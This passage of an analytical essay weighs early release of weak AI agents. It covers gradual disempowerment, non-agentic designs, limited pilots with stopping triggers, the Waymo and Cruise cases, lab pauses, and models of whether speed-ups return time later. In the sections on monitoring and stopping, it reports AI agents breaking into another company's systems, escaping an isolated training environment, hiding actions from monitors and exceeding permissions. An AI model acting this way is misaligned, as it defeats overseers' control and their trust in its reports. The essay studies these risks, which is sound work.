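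OpenAI can also reply that sales pay for precautions. Friar writes in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that growth funds safety as well as research and infrastructure. To judge whether this helps, we would need to know how the money is divided among them. If a company doubles its spending on everything, its safety researchers have twice the budget, but they also face stronger models sooner.

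### Handing over work one job at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power gradually, without a sudden jump in AI ability or a rebellion by AI. Economies and governments serve people, however imperfectly, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter even more that these institutions can't function without people. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

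A series of sensible decisions about AI could weaken this dependence on people. A firm that insists on close human oversight will be slower and more expensive than a competitor that doesn't. Employing a person also involves payroll taxes, a minimum wage and safety rules, few of which have equivalents for an AI agent. Once people expect machines to take over a job, firms stop training staff for it and students stop learning it, so human workers become scarce even before machines can do the job.

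If an AI assistant answers a firm's mail well, it makes sense for the firm to dismiss its clerk, and for its suppliers, its bank and the tax office to dismiss theirs. Eventually few people know how to do the work, and a strike by the remaining clerks would disrupt no one. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies then has less reason to listen to the former clerks, although nobody intended to weaken their position.

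Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing the profits to support people who have lost their jobs would not solve the problem, because citizens who used to fund the state would then depend on it for their income. The state would gain power over them just as it stopped needing their work. They conclude that people could lose control of society even if every AI system did exactly what it was told.

Kulveit and colleagues rely on history and economic reasoning. They have not measured the process, but they list the measurements researchers would need, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They note that workers' share of American national income has stayed near 60% for more than a century, despite repeated waves of automation. This suggests that the process had not advanced far by early 2025. But they argue that AI may eventually do nearly all mental work, whereas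 earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones.

That answer doesn't apply to weak agents, which still leave people plenty to do. To turn *Gradual Disempowerment* into an argument against early release, critics must add that small handovers now make larger ones more likely or harder to reverse. The decline in training partly supports this claim, because a firm that sees a mediocre assistant improve every year may stop hiring trainees long before the assistant can replace them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If agents never got much better than today's, people would probably keep most of their bargaining power.

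Advocates of early release can accept much of this and still argue that, if competition will push firms and governments to hand over work anyway, the process should start while people still have jobs, votes and the ability to strike. People could then pass the laws that Kulveit and colleagues suggest, such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and higher taxes on revenue from AI. But Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because firms have more reason to evade a rule the more it costs them, and countries that hold back may lose ground to those that don't. If developers instead keep their best agents for themselves, the public doesn't come to depend on those agents, but the developers gain an ability that nobody else has.

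### Why trustworthy agents could make it worse

A firm has to keep people to supervise an unreliable AI agent. If the agent quotes a wrong price every week, the firm needs a clerk who knows the right one. Every month without a mistake makes the clerk's salary harder to justify, and after a few good years the firm has let her go and can't manage without the agent.

Trust can also be misplaced. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note that when a system is usually right, people are more likely to trust it when it fails. More reliable agents or better-trained supervisors could reduce that problem, but they would not solve the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people are right to trust the agent and lose influence anyway.

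Governments have another reason to want obedient machines. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, if successfully controlled, would not take bribes, build their own power bases or refuse orders, as human officials may. Rulers would find that attractive, but citizens would lose the protection they get from soldiers and police officers who can refuse to act against them. Research that makes agents more controllable could therefore make it easier to replace such people. Mowshowitz also expects that, even if developers solved alignment "in every useful sense", competition would push people to remove human supervisors who no longer contributed anything.

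Better testing can't settle this disagreement. Suppose tests show an assistant handles mail safely, and the clerk turns off the approval step. Advocates of early release can say she has closed the use gap without causing harm. Someone worried about gradual disempowerment can agree that the assistant is safe and still regret that one more decision no longer needs a person. Reliability still matters, because unreliable agents cause harm of their own, but a low error rate is not enough to decide which jobs people should keep.

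### Speed and dependence are separate problems

Early release could speed up AI progress without making people dependent on AI. For example, software companies might spend heavily on coding agents while their engineers still check every change and can do the work themselves. Their spending would help pay for stronger models, but the companies could stop using the agents quickly and easily.

Dependence could also grow without any acceleration. If governments froze the training of new models tomorrow, firms could spend the next ten years handing over work to the models they already had. They would eventually reach the limits of those models, as the critique of gradual scenarios implies, but they might have lost a good deal of expertise by then. The objection that people could become too dependent on agents would therefore still apply even if early release sped up progress now and slowed it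 by the same amount later.

Faster progress and dependence can reinforce each other. Friar writes that as AI products become habits, people use them more deeply and persistently, which makes revenue more predictable and supports long-term investment. A firm that depends on its AI assistant therefore gives the developer steady revenue to build the next model.

### Withholding agency

The most ambitious alternative to early release is to build powerful AI that isn't an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain observations about the world. A second part would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities, weighing each theory by how simple it is and how well it fits the data. If an accountant asked about an invoice, the system might put the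 probability of fraud at 80%, but it would have no goal for what she did next.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act, and that most of the risk of losing control disappears if any one is missing. Their design removes goals and limits the system's actions to calculating probabilities. People could use it for research or to guard ordinary agents. Before an agent made a payment, for example, the guard would estimate the chance of harm and block the payment if the chance was too high. The guard would have to be at least as capable as the agent, so developers of non-agentic AI would need to keep up with the companies whose agents they hoped to restrain. When the proposal appeared, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on specialised problems far smaller than those that leading models handle.

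Even if the design works, someone could turn it into an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could write a program that repeatedly asks the system what an agent would do next, carries out the answer and reports the result. Mowshowitz predicts that people will do this to any non-agentic system. A world with powerful non-agentic AI and no agents would therefore have a very large engineering gap, and if the restrictions failed, autonomy could jump further than if agents had developed gradually. Bengio and colleagues agree that technical safeguards are not enough and call for laws and international treaties. They hope countries will agree on limits more easily if non-agentic AI can provide many of AI's benefits.

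Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, make a narrower proposal, opposing only fully autonomous agents. They define these as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", and they prefer agents that leave some control to people. They grade systems by how much control the model has over the program around it, from none to writing and running new code. After reviewing research and product marketing, they concluded that the risks grow as people give up control. To show why people should keep some control, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

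It is unclear which agents this would rule out in 2026. Coding agents now write and run code all day, often inside a restricted environment with limited permissions. They are fully autonomous if writing and running new code is enough, but perhaps not if the restrictions count as constraints. Either way, Mitchell and colleagues would allow an office assistant with a fixed set of tools. Bengio and colleagues also accept that narrow agents might be safe to operate if their abilities are limited enough, although they warn that several such agents could collude. So neither proposal rules out every trusted weak agent.

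Withholding agency from AI systems would do less to prevent dependence than to prevent loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still officially make every decision but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. An AI system could give that advice without being an agent.

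## The case for limited deployment with conditions for stopping

Some people would accept early deployment if the developer can withdraw an agent and is prepared to halt the next step based on what it learns. Mowshowitz, who supports releasing today's models, thinks iterative deployment is good only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop". Studying each release can't serve that purpose if the developer will proceed to the next one whatever it finds.

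Mowshowitz also distinguishes open deployment, where the developer publishes the model and anyone can run a copy, from closed deployment, where the model stays on the developer's servers and customers send it requests. He thinks a developer can responsibly move much faster with closed deployment because it can respond to problems by cutting off a customer, removing a tool or restoring an earlier version. An open release also makes any judgement that a model is weak less reliable, since the model will still be available when someone writes a better scaffold for it.

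"Stopping" can mean withdrawing an agent from its users or holding back the next model. Withdrawal protects the people who use the agent, but it doesn't answer the objection that early release speeds up progress, because a developer could suspend an office assistant and still train its successor at full speed. Limited deployment therefore needs conditions for both kinds of stopping.

### Limits, tests and triggers

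Suppose a developer wants to let its office assistant pay invoices. The developer first limits the assistant to 50 pilot firms and to payments of no more than €200. The assistant may pay suppliers already on a list but may not change their bank details. If each firm makes 20 payments a week, the assistant can misdirect at most €200,000 a week, which the developer could afford to refund.

The developer then monitors what the assistant does. A clerk who approves nearly everything is a poor monitor, so someone else checks a sample of payments, and a second AI model might read the logs and flag suspicious steps. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes a similar arrangement for the agents its staff use and says it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. But monitoring can fail. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports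 that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. Mowshowitz warns that a model able to defeat one safeguard can probably defeat others, so he would count several layers as one extra chance to catch a failure. A weak agent is less likely to defeat the safeguards, which is a reason to begin with one.

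Before the pilot starts, the developer should write down what result would justify wider access. If each payment independently has a probability p of going badly wrong, the chance of n payments without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so after n such payments the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than one payment in 1,000 fails, it needs about 3,000 payments without a failure, or three weeks of the pilot. Showing that fewer than one in a million fails would take three million payments, or more than 57 years. The pilot could therefore justify raising the limit to €500, but not granting a permission where a one-in-a-million mistake would ruin someone. Because fraudsters choose when to attack, the developer should also hire people to attack the assistant, in addition to counting ordinary payments. If the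 developer switches to a new model, it would have to restart the count.

The developer also writes down what would lead it to narrow access. For example, a single payment to an account that isn't on the list might lead it to suspend payments at all fifty firms within the hour, until engineers have found the cause and repeated the test. Narrowing access should require less evidence than widening it, because a needless suspension only inconveniences the firms for a few days. Some findings must also delay the next model, so that the developer learns when to stop. If the assistant hid a mistake from the clerk, the developer might refuse to release a more capable version until it could explain why the assistant did so. Someone who isn't responsible for sales should make that decision.

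Developers often leave out the written test. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access and says it will do so until better safeguards justify restoring access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company has not said what those safeguards would look like.

### Waymo and Cruise

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, expanded in roughly this way. In 2017 it offered rides to volunteers in the suburbs of Phoenix, with a safety driver at the wheel. In October 2020 it opened driverless rides to the public within about 50 square miles of those suburbs. In San Francisco it started again with tighter limits, carrying selected testers with a specialist in the car from 2021, its own employees with nobody at the wheel in 2022, and anyone with the app from June 2024. It began taking public passengers on freeways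 in November 2025, almost two years after it began taking employees on them.

This caution produced unusually good evidence. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found that Waymo's driverless cars in four cities had an 85% lower rate of crashes with a suspected serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. The researchers work for Waymo, but they published in a peer-reviewed journal. Deaths are rarer and so harder to assess. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Waymo had driven 127 million miles by September 2025.

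Waymo has expanded its service slowly, but it has been less willing to cut it back. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that the company's cars were illegally passing stopped school buses, and asked Waymo to keep them off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off children. Waymo kept the cars running, updated their software and later issued a recall.

Regulators can restrict a service when the company running it does not, as California's did with Cruise, which belonged to General Motors. In August 2023, the state allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its fleet at the request of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped,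 but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over and dragged her about 20 feet. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company halted its driverless cars nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

California could stop Cruise because it controlled the permits and few people yet depended on the cars. The smaller fleet had reduced the chances for an accident but had not removed the fault. The case also shows the danger of relying on a company to report its own failures. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report that left out the dragging.

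Regulators would find AI office assistants harder to supervise than self-driving taxis. They can use a taxi's record in Phoenix to help predict how it will drive there in the future, but they can learn little about how an assistant will handle payments from a thousand emails it has written well. A user can also give an assistant a new kind of task by typing an instruction, which a passenger can't do with a taxi.

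### Slowing progress until society is ready

Conditions on a single product do little if other companies soon offer the same ability without them. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that an ability becomes cheaper and spreads after the leading developers first reach it. She calls the time before it spreads an "adaptation buffer", which governments and companies should use to prepare. For example, a developer with an agent that is good at finding fraud could offer it to banks before criminals have anything comparable. This works only if the banks can adapt before the buffer ends. If they need two years to complete the adaptation cycle that Bernardi and colleagues propose, and criminals will have the same ability in one, somebody must speed up the banks or slow down the spread.

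Other proposals would slow the leading developers themselves. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He says a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone, and studying their alignment was like investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His reasoning fits the conditional view well, since it implies that a delay is of little use until people have built fairly capable agents, but it doesn't imply that they need to have sold those agents.

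Amodei would still have companies train and release new models, but they would first take adequate time to make them safe. Outside evaluators working inside each company, with access similar to an employee's, would confirm this. He also wants developers in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states. In November he proposed laws to support this. Under these laws, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), authorities could block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk.

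His proposal would also require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next generation. This would slow research that a ban on selling agents would not affect. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Mynavi News reports that the company will still use new models for safety and security work during the wait, once it has checked that they are safe to use internally. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models might reach a critical level of ability once AI is improving itself. On that assumption, Anthropic's waits would add 12 weeks in total, while the proposed legal minimum would add a year to 18 months. Even the longer delay might be too short for a legislature to respond.

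The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios, wants a much longer delay. In its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* describes the plan as a "verified slowdown" in which several companies in several countries advance gradually and disclose everything except the models. Outsiders could then check their work, and researchers would have about a decade to solve alignment.

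The plan would still deploy an enormous amount of AI. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the scenario includes "economic growth roughly doubling every year", with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Such a slowdown might leave time to close the use and preparedness gaps, but it offers little to people who fear dependence, since hardly anyone could threaten to strike by 2035.

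The agreement might also create a new overhang. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement notes that progress in the scenario comes mostly from more computing power, because governments deliberately hold back better algorithms. If the agreement collapsed after several years of building data centres, developers could apply the neglected algorithms to far more chips than exist today, which would be a hardware overhang in the original sense. Another commenter would rather restrict chips and let algorithms improve slowly, which he thinks could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. That approach could fail if a sufficiently efficient algorithm needed few chips.

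### Whether developers stop

Promises to stop have not lasted well. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its precautions. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A dangerous test result might therefore not lead to a pause if a rival was close behind. Rivals usually are close. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

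Companies have nevertheless stopped several times since then. OpenAI did so in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company suspended training intended for deployment for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days after that run started, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

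In September a research model used a configuration error to get out of a supposedly isolated training environment and reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused the training and internal use of its most capable models and had teams of agents look for other ways out. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune reported. The pause was short, but OpenAI found specific weaknesses and changed how it trains models.

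OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. In mid-November OpenAI still cited it as an example of a model it was holding back. Of these cases, this comes closest to what Mowshowitz asks for, because a test result prevented the next release and the company gave up sales it had expected.

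Anthropic then delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that the extra time helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that the company had launched two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. It adds that outsiders can't check the original training date or the new one, though it notes that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

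These episodes show that a company can stop despite competition, but they are much weaker evidence that one would stop for a year, or while a rival was overtaking it. In each case, the company itself decided when to stop and when it had done enough to continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of how Anthropic would find that out, or why it would then keep its word.

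### Too little exposure, too much competition

Supporters of early release can object that limits prevent much of the learning they want. Firms that volunteer for a pilot probably have careful managers and tidy accounts, so developers would learn little from them about a small shop where one person does everything. Lawmakers may ignore a product with fifty customers. Limits can also widen the use gap they are supposed to manage. If a developer keeps its assistant at fifty firms for two years and then opens it to everyone, permissions withheld for two years come into use in a week. The developer could reduce that problem by expanding in stages, as Waymo did, but Waymo took more than eight years to get from volunteers to public rides on freeways. If a developer tested one agent for that long, the agent would be obsolete by the end.

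Opponents of early release doubt that the limits would last. A pilot firm that must approve each payment will want the same freedom as a competitor whose assistant pays without approval. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) compares today's AI race with the early steam industry. Owners in that industry argued that rapid innovation made rules obsolete, but boilers were still exploding frequently in the early 1900s.

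Governments face the same pressure. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not. This is a stronger argument against halting frontier development than against limiting a product, since a rule that American AI office assistants may pay only known suppliers gives China very little. But companies may accept limits on sales while continuing research at full speed. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, responding to Amodei's September essay, thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new abilities from the public. The public would then be using weak agents while developers used much stronger ones in-house.

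Outside evaluators could at least report how large the gap between the two had become. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let them in, and METR has begun this work at Anthropic. But Mowshowitz says neither company has given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because both want to protect trade secrets.

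## Whether faster progress now means slower progress later

Releasing weak agents early, whether to everyone or to fifty firms, may cost people some of the time they have left before stronger ones arrive. Christiano put a price on that time in 2023. Suppose better agents bring AI progress forward by one day. People lose a day in which they could have prepared. But someone would have made some of those improvements later anyway, so later progress slows down and people get r days back, where r is the return rate. If each later day is worth v of today's days, the net value of the speed-up, in present days, is

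rv − 1

The formula covers only time. It leaves out the harm that early agents do and the lessons people learn from using them.

Christiano guessed that r was 0.5 and v was 2, which makes the net value zero. He was sympathetic to values of r from 0 to 0.9, a range wide enough to change the answer. If r is 0.25, a later day must be worth more than four present days for the speed-up to be worthwhile. If r is 0.9, a later day needs to be worth only a little over 1.1 present days, so almost anyone who expects people to use the later time better should welcome the speed-up. If r is below zero, faster progress now also makes later progress faster, so people lose time both now and later, and a higher v makes the loss worse.

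If releasing an office assistant brings progress forward by 30 days, dangerous systems arrive 15 days sooner when r is 0.5 and 45 days sooner when r is −0.5.

### Where the guesses came from

Christiano set v above 1 because he expected safety researchers and governments to do more with each day as the danger came closer. In his debate with Conjecture, he said that most of the safety community's current work was worth less than a tenth as much as work done closer to a catastrophe. For that kind of work alone, an r of 0.1 would be enough to break even. He also thought that an extra day for making policy in 2023 was worth more than two a few years earlier, and he expected that value to double several more times. He thought it implausible that altruists do most of the useful policy research and would not work harder as the risks became concrete, because the amount and quality of that research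 had already risen.

His reasons for a positive r were that the easy improvements run out and that money can't immediately buy more chips or trained staff. If AI companies buy every available chip this year, they can train bigger models next year. To scale up again, they must wait for TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced chips, to make more, and the increase after that requires TSMC to build new factories.

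Growth in research effort is another reason to expect a positive r. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models how AI could speed up its own development, and assumes for its calculations that research effort triples every year. If three times the effort does a job three times as fast, a job that takes 24 hours now will take eight hours next year. Finishing it now therefore brings next year's milestones forward by only eight hours, so r is about 0.67.

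This assumes that today's releases don't affect how fast research effort grows. If a release directly gains one day and also attracts enough money to raise research effort by 1% throughout the year, next year's milestones arrive about another two days sooner, and r drops to roughly −1.5. If the release directly gains 30 days, the same 1% lowers r only to about 0.6. So the sign of r depends on how much investment a release attracts compared with how many easy improvements it uses up.

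### Agents and chips

Christiano expected r to vary between kinds of progress. If everyone in AI did everything a day earlier, every milestone would arrive a day earlier and nobody would get any time back. The average r across all kinds of progress must therefore be zero, so if some kinds return time, others take away more time than they seem to. He thought r was probably above zero for all software, and well below zero for making more or better chips.

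The amount already invested in a field explains most of the difference. A field with little investment can expand quickly once people take an interest, so a late start does little lasting harm. For example, programmers can add a memory to an agent in a few weeks. Christiano said much the same of chain-of-thought prompting, which he considered so obvious that someone would soon have thought of it. By contrast, the chip industry already invests heavily and a factory takes years to build, so a company that starts late will find it hard to catch up. But buying existing chips uses up a limited supply and leaves fewer for next year.

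By this reasoning, r for work on agents has probably fallen since 2023. Christiano's guess of 0.5 was for a neglected field, but developers now train their models to act as agents and sell coding agents as a main product. OpenAI's gains on ARC-AGI-3 showed that some easy improvements remain, but the companies are already paying people to look for them.

The value of v may have fallen as well. If Amodei is right that today's models can teach researchers much more than those of 2023 could, some of the valuable later time that Christiano wanted to save has already begun, and later days have less of an advantage over a day in 2026. Someone could accept both of Christiano's guesses for 2023 and still conclude that the same speed-up is a bad trade today.

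### Momentum

Early success may also speed up later work. Christiano knew of this objection but said that both theory and the previous ten years of AI pointed "pretty strongly" the other way. He did not set out the analysis.

Conjecture, by contrast, argued that AI researchers could have taken several routes and settled on very large general models because GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew attention to scaling. If those models had attracted less notice, researchers might have spent years on smaller, specialised systems. An early success would then use up easy improvements and also determine what the field worked on next. A popular office assistant could similarly lead researchers to work on agents that run businesses.

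A commenter in that debate described an attempt at AI Impacts to test the question on data from AI and other technologies. The researchers compared two simple models of progress. In the first, an underlying trend rises over time, and each new system lands randomly above or below it. An unusually good system doesn't change the trend, so progress afterwards seems slow until the trend catches up. In the second, advances of random size arrive at random times, and each builds on the last. Progress has no trend to return to, so a large advance makes every later milestone arrive earlier.

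The first picture implies an r close to 1 and the second an r of zero. The data looked more like the second, since a large advance did not seem to affect the later rate of progress. If that holds for agents, people lose the whole day, however valuable later time is. But the analysis was preliminary and unpublished, and it used a small dataset and no rigorous statistics. It also dealt mostly with technologies that were still improving exponentially, so it is weak evidence about one that is running out of easy gains. The commenter still thought Christiano was probably right, though their own best guess was a third picture, in which researchers draw on a limited stock of advances. The group had not tested that picture.

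### Pauses in other technologies

Historical pauses offer another way to estimate r. If people stop developing a technology for some years and progress then jumps to where it would have been without the pause, the pause has only postponed the gains, which would suggest a high r. If progress resumes at its old pace, the pause has caused a lasting delay, which would suggest an r near zero.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search for such leaps. The researcher looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress from a database with 135 entries and from 21 case studies. He found no good example of a technology that followed a clear trend, paused because of something outside the technology, and then grew rapidly back to the trend.

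The land speed record came closest. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and apart from a record in 1947, progress did not resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. Once a driver put one in a car, the record rose very fast for two years, but it did not quite return to the earlier trend before stalling again. Few people put much money into breaking the record, so someone might have tried a jet car sooner if the record had mattered more.

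Optical cables fit the expected shape better, since their capacity stopped improving and then jumped back to the trend. But this happened because engineers needed three new techniques at once, not because an outside event had held them up. America's ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933 was an outside pause. The researcher could not find comparable figures for the cost of making alcohol, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost.

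In the LessWrong discussion *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, one reader offered a military counterexample, the naval treaties that limited warships between the world wars. Aircraft kept improving while the treaties held, and the United States then entered the war with seven large aircraft carriers and built 27 more before it ended. The researcher found a possible overhang for the American navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. He also concluded that nobody had data on ship tonnage reliable enough to settle the question. Another commenter thought the war itself explained the carriers, because the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan.

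AI Impacts suggests several reasons why leaps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Biologists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and the rules that replaced the ban a year later were still stricter than those before it. A ban also discourages investors and students, who may not come back when it ends. If the banned technology was a major use of some component, that component improves more slowly too.

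A reader of AI Impacts replied that AI may be different because its bottleneck might be computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not developers pause. But AI now accounts for so much of the demand for advanced chips that a long pause would also slow chipmaking. Critics of the overhang argument also point out that it holds only if a side effect of pausing outweighs the direct effect, which is delay. That can happen, but anyone who claims it should have to show it for the particular pause under discussion.

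Most of these cases concern bans on whole technologies. A leap is more likely when a company holds back an agent, because it can release the finished agent without waiting for a law to be repealed, investors already know the agent exists, and the engineers are still at the company. The jet car is the best comparison, because other people kept improving the engine while nobody was using it for land speed records. Developers would similarly keep improving their models for chatbots and for their own research. But aircraft makers didn't need racing drivers to pay for jet engines. If sales of agents pay for a large part of the next model, withholding agents would also make the later leap smaller.

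### Spending, revenue and ability since 2024

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, the four largest spenders on AI infrastructure, have invested $1.1 trillion since the boom began in 2023. They planned to spend another $745 billion in 2026, according to CNews' *ИИ-бум на $10 трлн «дал трещину». Отменено строительство 47 ЦОДов* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Revenue has grown from a much smaller base. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that it has roughly tripled each year, with Anthropic among the exceptions.

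AI ability has kept rising too. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet less than 19 months before Cunningham and colleagues published their paper. METR's time horizons rose steeply over roughly the same period.

None of these figures shows the slowdown that a high r would eventually produce, but they can't rule one out, because the companies kept increasing their spending. A developer that gets half as much progress from each dollar but spends twice as much appears to progress at the same rate.

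It is also hard to tell how much of this growth came from releasing products. The growth in customers' payments obviously did, but the cause of the growth in computing power is less clear. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which was long before anyone sold a chatbot, so releasing products did not start that trend. It may have kept the trend going, because a laboratory can multiply a $1 million budget several times by publishing good research papers, but nobody would spend $745 billion in a year without expecting customers.

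So far, those expectations matter more than the payments themselves. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors, rather than customers, finance most of what AI laboratories spend. Withholding an agent would therefore cost a developer some revenue at once, but the conclusions investors drew would affect it more. Among other things, Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to reveal how financing costs respond to better models.

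A former governor of India's central bank argues in a column for Mint that spending also causes releases, because heavy investment in training puts laboratories under pressure to show revenue quickly. He gives the example of Ode, a joint venture through which Anthropic's engineers help companies outside the technology industry use AI. If he is right, deployment and spending are linked partly because spending leads to deployment, whereas critics of release worry that deployment leads to spending. A developer with less to repay would then be in less of a hurry to sell.

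Some of the acceleration comes from agents that developers use themselves. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models in-house had grown 100-fold in six months. At Anthropic, the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though lines of code are a poor measure of progress. Both companies could have used their agents this way without selling them.

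### Data from customers

Training the next agent on records of how customers used the last one could also make r negative for deployment. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, more capable AI attracts more use, which generates data that makes AI more capable.

There is little public evidence on how strong this loop is. Cunningham and colleagues found very few estimates of what laboratories spend on data of any kind, so outsiders can't work out how much customers' records add. Even the looser process OpenAI describes, in which customers show it where its products fail, could matter a great deal. If a thousand firms complain that an assistant loses track of partly paid invoices, engineers can build a training exercise on such invoices without seeing any firm's accounts.

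### Feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They multiply three numbers, and AI could do this if the product were above 1.

The first number is the return on research. They set it at 1, because they estimate that both research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have tripled each year. The last is how much ability rises with efficiency. Each time efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7, models gain roughly 6.5 points on the Epoch index. The number in the middle is how much one extra point of ability adds to research effort. Nobody has measured this well, so they work out how large it would need to be:

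1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 0.15

For AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, each new point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came over the 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each point added about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration over this period, but believe the effect of each point is growing.

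This result weakens the case for a strongly negative r through research alone, but it doesn't show that r is positive. The calculation leaves out the loops that run through money and customers' data, which matter most for commercial release. Including them would require knowing how strongly ability raises revenue, how strongly computing power and data raise ability, and how much extra computing helps research. Cunningham and colleagues leave that estimate for later, partly because they expect these loops to work more slowly, but they have no doubt that the loops exist at the level of a single company, which can buy more chips as it grows. A release could therefore speed up progress considerably even if AI never came close to sustaining its own acceleration.

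### The data-centre slowdown

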